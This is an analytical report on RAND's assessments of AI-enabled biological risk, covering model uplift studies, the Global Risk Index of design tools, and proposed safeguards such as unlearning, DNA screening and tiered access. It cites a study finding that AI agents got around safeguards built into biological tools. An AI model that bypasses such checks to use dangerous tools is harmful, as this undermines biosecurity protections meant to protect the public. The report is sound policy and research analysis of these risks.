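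Anthropic became more worried over the following months. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic treats that model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it is not certain that the model can. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time.

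The same card describes an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without one, so the exercise did not test that opinion.

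Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some errors were large, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Lee and colleagues hope that a diligent non-expert could correct an agent's mistakes, but these findings make that look optimistic, at least for biological judgement as opposed to running software.

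Hong and colleagues' trial is still the best evidence here on laboratory work, but the models it used are now more than a year old. Reflection reported in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

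## How RAND rates design tools and what it recommends

The 2025 Global Risk Index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience surveyed more than 1,100 biological tools and rated 57 of the most advanced by how much they might help someone do harm. It covered far more software, in much less depth, than RAND's studies of language models, which measured what people or agents did with the models. According to Zakaria, one aim was to identify the tools that most needed closer assessment, so the ratings are an initial screening rather than test results.

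The researchers divided the field into eight categories:

- viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogens' properties
- prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- planning, simulating and automating experiments

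A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. The researchers thought 367 of these 1,131 tools might have frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of the 367 to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

They then assessed what each of the 57 tools could do that would be useful to someone making a weapon, and roughly how finished the tool was and how easily a person could get it. They combined the two assessments into one score. Thirteen tools were rated red, which RAND describes as high concern, and 15 were rated amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

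Combining the two assessments makes sense because a dangerous tool that nobody outside one company can use is less worrying than the same tool on a public website. But a composite score can hide the reason for a rating. One tool might be rated amber because it is very capable but hard to obtain, and another because it is easy to obtain but only moderately useful. A government would want to treat them differently.

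### What a red rating measures

The index rates tools on their potential for misuse, not on observed harm. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no one who had caused real-world harm by misusing a biological AI tool. The index also doesn't measure uplift, so a tool rated red might let a user do much more than older software does, or only slightly more.

Some laboratory evidence on AI designs has begun to appear. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and made working viruses from them. This is good evidence that AI designs can work outside a computer, but it doesn't show that a less skilled person could have done the same.

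The index's most quoted finding is that over 60 per cent of the red tools are open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 61.5 per cent for what is evidently the same group, which works out at eight of the thirteen. The result partly reflects the method, because availability counts towards the score and open-source tools are easy to get. To find out whether developers are unusually open with dangerous tools, one would need scores for capability alone and the open-source share of all 57 tools. The figure still matters for policy, because restrictions on access would come too late for most of the red tools.

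The 13 red-rated tools make up 23 per cent of the 57 scored, but that share can't be applied to all biological tools, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced and did not score the rest. The ratings also leave out benefits. A tool that predicts how a virus will change could be rated red for the same ability that makes it useful to vaccine developers. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments.

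Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed. This makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check. The obvious reason for withholding the names is security, since attackers could use a list of the red tools to decide where to look. But other researchers cannot dispute a rating they have not seen, which makes the index harder to rely on as a basis for regulation.

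### Severity, skill and a continuous watch

A scoring method that RAND published in February 2026 focuses more on the user. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, which catalogues think-tank publications, it has two axes. One is the severity of a biological change, judged for five viral functions, such as which hosts a virus can infect and how it spreads. The other is the technical capability a person would need to make the change, including how far AI lowers that requirement.

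Keeping the axes separate preserves information that a composite score would lose, since a composite could give the same score to an extremely severe change that only a few laboratories could make and a less severe one that many people could make. RAND suggests using the scores to set regulatory red lines and requirements for federal funding. Funding rules would apply only to developers who take US government money, but that includes many at universities, whom laws written for large AI companies tend to miss.

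The skill axis will need frequent revision. Once an agent can choose and run a tool for someone, that person needs less skill to use it, even if the tool itself has not changed. Lee and colleagues found that agents could do this in simple cases.

The index also risks going out of date. Most of its 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, and RAND calls existing assessments mostly static. RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory would keep the ratings current. Automated searches would look for new tools, a specialised language model would sort them by apparent risk using their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that seemed most important. This should be much faster than repeating the survey by hand, but the first sort would depend on developers' descriptions, which won't mention risks the developers haven't noticed.

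RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and give more detailed assessments to governments it trusts. It also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans and receive a risk estimate with suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result would not certify that the tool is safe.

### From more testing to specific safeguards

RAND's policy advice on AI and biology has become more specific since 2024. After their red-team exercise, Mouton and colleagues mainly wanted better tests, with more language models and more researchers.

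In a *Nature* comment later that year, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) asked governments to decide which dangers deserved the most attention. Two of the five authors, including McKelvey, worked at RAND, and three at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how GPT-4o helped people with routine laboratory tasks, and argued that much more testing was needed. The comment drew on decades of experience in reducing the risk that biological research might cause a pandemic. Concentrating on pandemics is practical because a rule aimed at every conceivable misuse of biology would cover a large part of ordinary research.

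In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research attended, according to RAND. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025) reports that participants called for measurable "if-then" thresholds, under which a developer must take a specified precaution if its model shows a specified capability. These were the participants' views, not RAND's recommendations.

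If-then rules are attractive because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The difficulty is measuring whether a threshold has been crossed. For example, a rule might require action once a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues' trial was inconclusive on whether 2025 models had done that.

RAND authors Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues assessed safeguards in a September 2025 working paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*. They collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which had covered only one or a few measures. They arranged the proposals by the step towards a weapon that each might interrupt, then judged how feasible and effective each would be. Their seven top-priority strategies contain twelve separate measures (Dettman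 and colleagues, 2026, the journal version).

| Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Unlearning and information removal | Taking dangerous knowledge out of AI models (five measures) |
| Filters for design tools | Software that checks what users enter and what the tool produces |
| AI agents for biosecurity | Using agents for defence |
| Safety bug bounties | Paying people who find and report weaknesses |
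| Enforcement of existing protections | Applying the rules that already cover materials and equipment |
| Biosurveillance and bioattribution | Noticing outbreaks and tracing their source |
| Screening before DNA synthesis | Checking records of how a sequence came about before anyone makes it |

The ranking is based on projected feasibility and impact, so it is informed opinion about measures, many of which nobody has yet tried on a large scale. Only some of the seven measures act on the AI itself. The others would work in much the same way whether an attacker used a chatbot, a design tool or neither, so they depend less on accurate forecasts about AI.

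Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that safeguards built into biological tools did not reliably stop current AI agents from using the tools. This strengthens the case for checks outside the tools, such as verifying users before they get access and screening DNA orders.

RAND also held a workshop with Helena, an organisation that develops projects on global problems. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the possible safeguards that participants produced, along with early plans for carrying them out and a division of responsibilities. Here too the ideas are the participants' own. Steph Guerra, who helped write the proceedings, is also the lead author of RAND's fullest set of recommendations, published in August 2026.

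### The nine-part strategy

The August report proposes nine measures in four groups. Axios says the measures would manage access to potentially dangerous information, disrupt access to the materials for a weapon, detect signs of misuse, and deter would-be attackers. They include controls on biological tools and datasets. Guerra told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches", in which a later measure may catch an attacker whom an earlier one missed.

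The case for layering safeguards rests on differences between attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND's team described six types, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences are close to America's. A lone attacker with little training may fail for lack of information or materials. A state has its own scientists and laboratories, so controls on information and materials will seldom stop it, but it has more to lose from retaliation. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

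Layers of safeguards add less protection when the same attackers can beat all of them. In a hypothetical example, three safeguards each stop half of all attempts. If their failures are independent, one attempt in eight gets past all three, but if the same well-equipped half of attackers can beat every safeguard, half of all attempts get through and the second and third safeguards add nothing. This is why the strategy needs deterrence as well as more controls on information and materials.

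Deterrence here includes public health. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become clearly feasible. Preparedness is meant to deter attackers because they have less to gain from releasing a disease that the target can contain quickly. This should influence a government weighing costs and benefits more than a cult that wants to cause as much death as possible. Preparedness would also help against natural outbreaks, so much of the money would be well spent even if no attack came.

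For detection, the report recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A worrying chatbot conversation or an unusual DNA order may mean nothing by itself, but the two together could justify an inquiry. The companies would have to share information about customers, nearly all of whom would be innocent. ScholarPeer's account doesn't specify how large that group would be or who would investigate.

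According to ScholarPeer, the report covers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one afterwards. Countries officially reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, so by that count the threshold would be around 70 million. In February 2025, NTI ran an exercise in Munich about a fictional engineered virus that killed 60 million people, which would fall a little short of the threshold. The limit keeps attention on the worst cases, but the nine measures are therefore not a plan for the much smaller attacks that make up the historical record.

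### Open science and tiered access

RAND wants to restrict some tools and data that researchers use to find new drugs, and the main objection to its strategy is that this would slow medicine down. Biology has gained a great deal from openness. AlphaFold 2, for example, was trained on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had been adding to for decades.

Guerra accepts that openness has been good for biology. Drug companies already keep much of their data and software private, so the greater concern is open material, including what universities and research institutes release. Guerra told Axios that the answer is to fund large projects that produce the data needed to cure diseases, and to "create tiered systems of access" so that legitimate scientists can use the datasets with the most potential for misuse. Presumably, most data would stay open and only those datasets would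 require checks.

In the NTI report *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) also propose tiers for the tools. They argue that managed access makes illegitimate use less likely and provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which is impossible once anyone can download it anonymously.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research network, disagrees about the tools available now. Its *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that without well-defined threat models, nobody can say which tools should be restricted, who should run a managed access system or who should get access. Answering these questions would take an interagency task force or a new federal agency. Managed access would also hinder developers who want to improve existing tools, and the academic groups that make many of them could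 not afford to run it.

The cost argument is strong for a small university group but weaker for the large data projects Guerra has in mind, which could budget for access controls from the start. Companies also manage restricted access already. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, its protein design system, to selected researchers, and Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of its most capable model.

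RAND's ratings meet only part of EBRC's demand for threat models. The index can help identify tools that deserve a closer look, and the 2026 scoring method also accounts for the skill an attacker would need, but neither determines who counts as a legitimate user. Legitimacy would be especially hard to determine for a student, an independent researcher or a scientist at an institution little known abroad.

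Tiered access would also come too late for the red tools that are already open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Tiers could do much more for future tools and unreleased data, where Guerra's proposal is most convincing.

### Acting across borders

Zakaria drew five recommendations from the index, which are to repeat the assessments and follow trends, test the priority tools in depth, fund safeguards and oversight, improve the assessment method, and coordinate international governance. Coordination matters in practice because, ScholarPeer reports, several of the defences in the August strategy would be weaker if the United States acted alone. If one country restricts a tool, a group elsewhere can release something similar, and an attacker turned away by one DNA supplier can try another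 abroad. Preparing hospitals and disease surveillance at home depends less on foreign agreement.

Agreement will be hard to reach because developers work in 76 countries, whose governments regulate biology and software differently. Some of these governments have little capacity to assess a protein model. Halstead argues that the dispersion of developers also makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. Hundreds of university laboratories would find it hard to notice when one of them broke a promise.

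RAND's most concrete contribution would be the Observatory. According to RAND, no global body is dedicated to tracking biological AI tools and giving early warning about them, and oversight is fragmented across countries and institutions. Shared ratings could at least give governments a common picture of which tools to worry about. RAND would still have to decide which governments to trust with the detailed versions, and those governments would need some power to act. Manlangit and colleagues note that the index does not map which countries have relevant rules.

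Progress may be slow even where governments agree. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of the nine defences would take more than four years to build.
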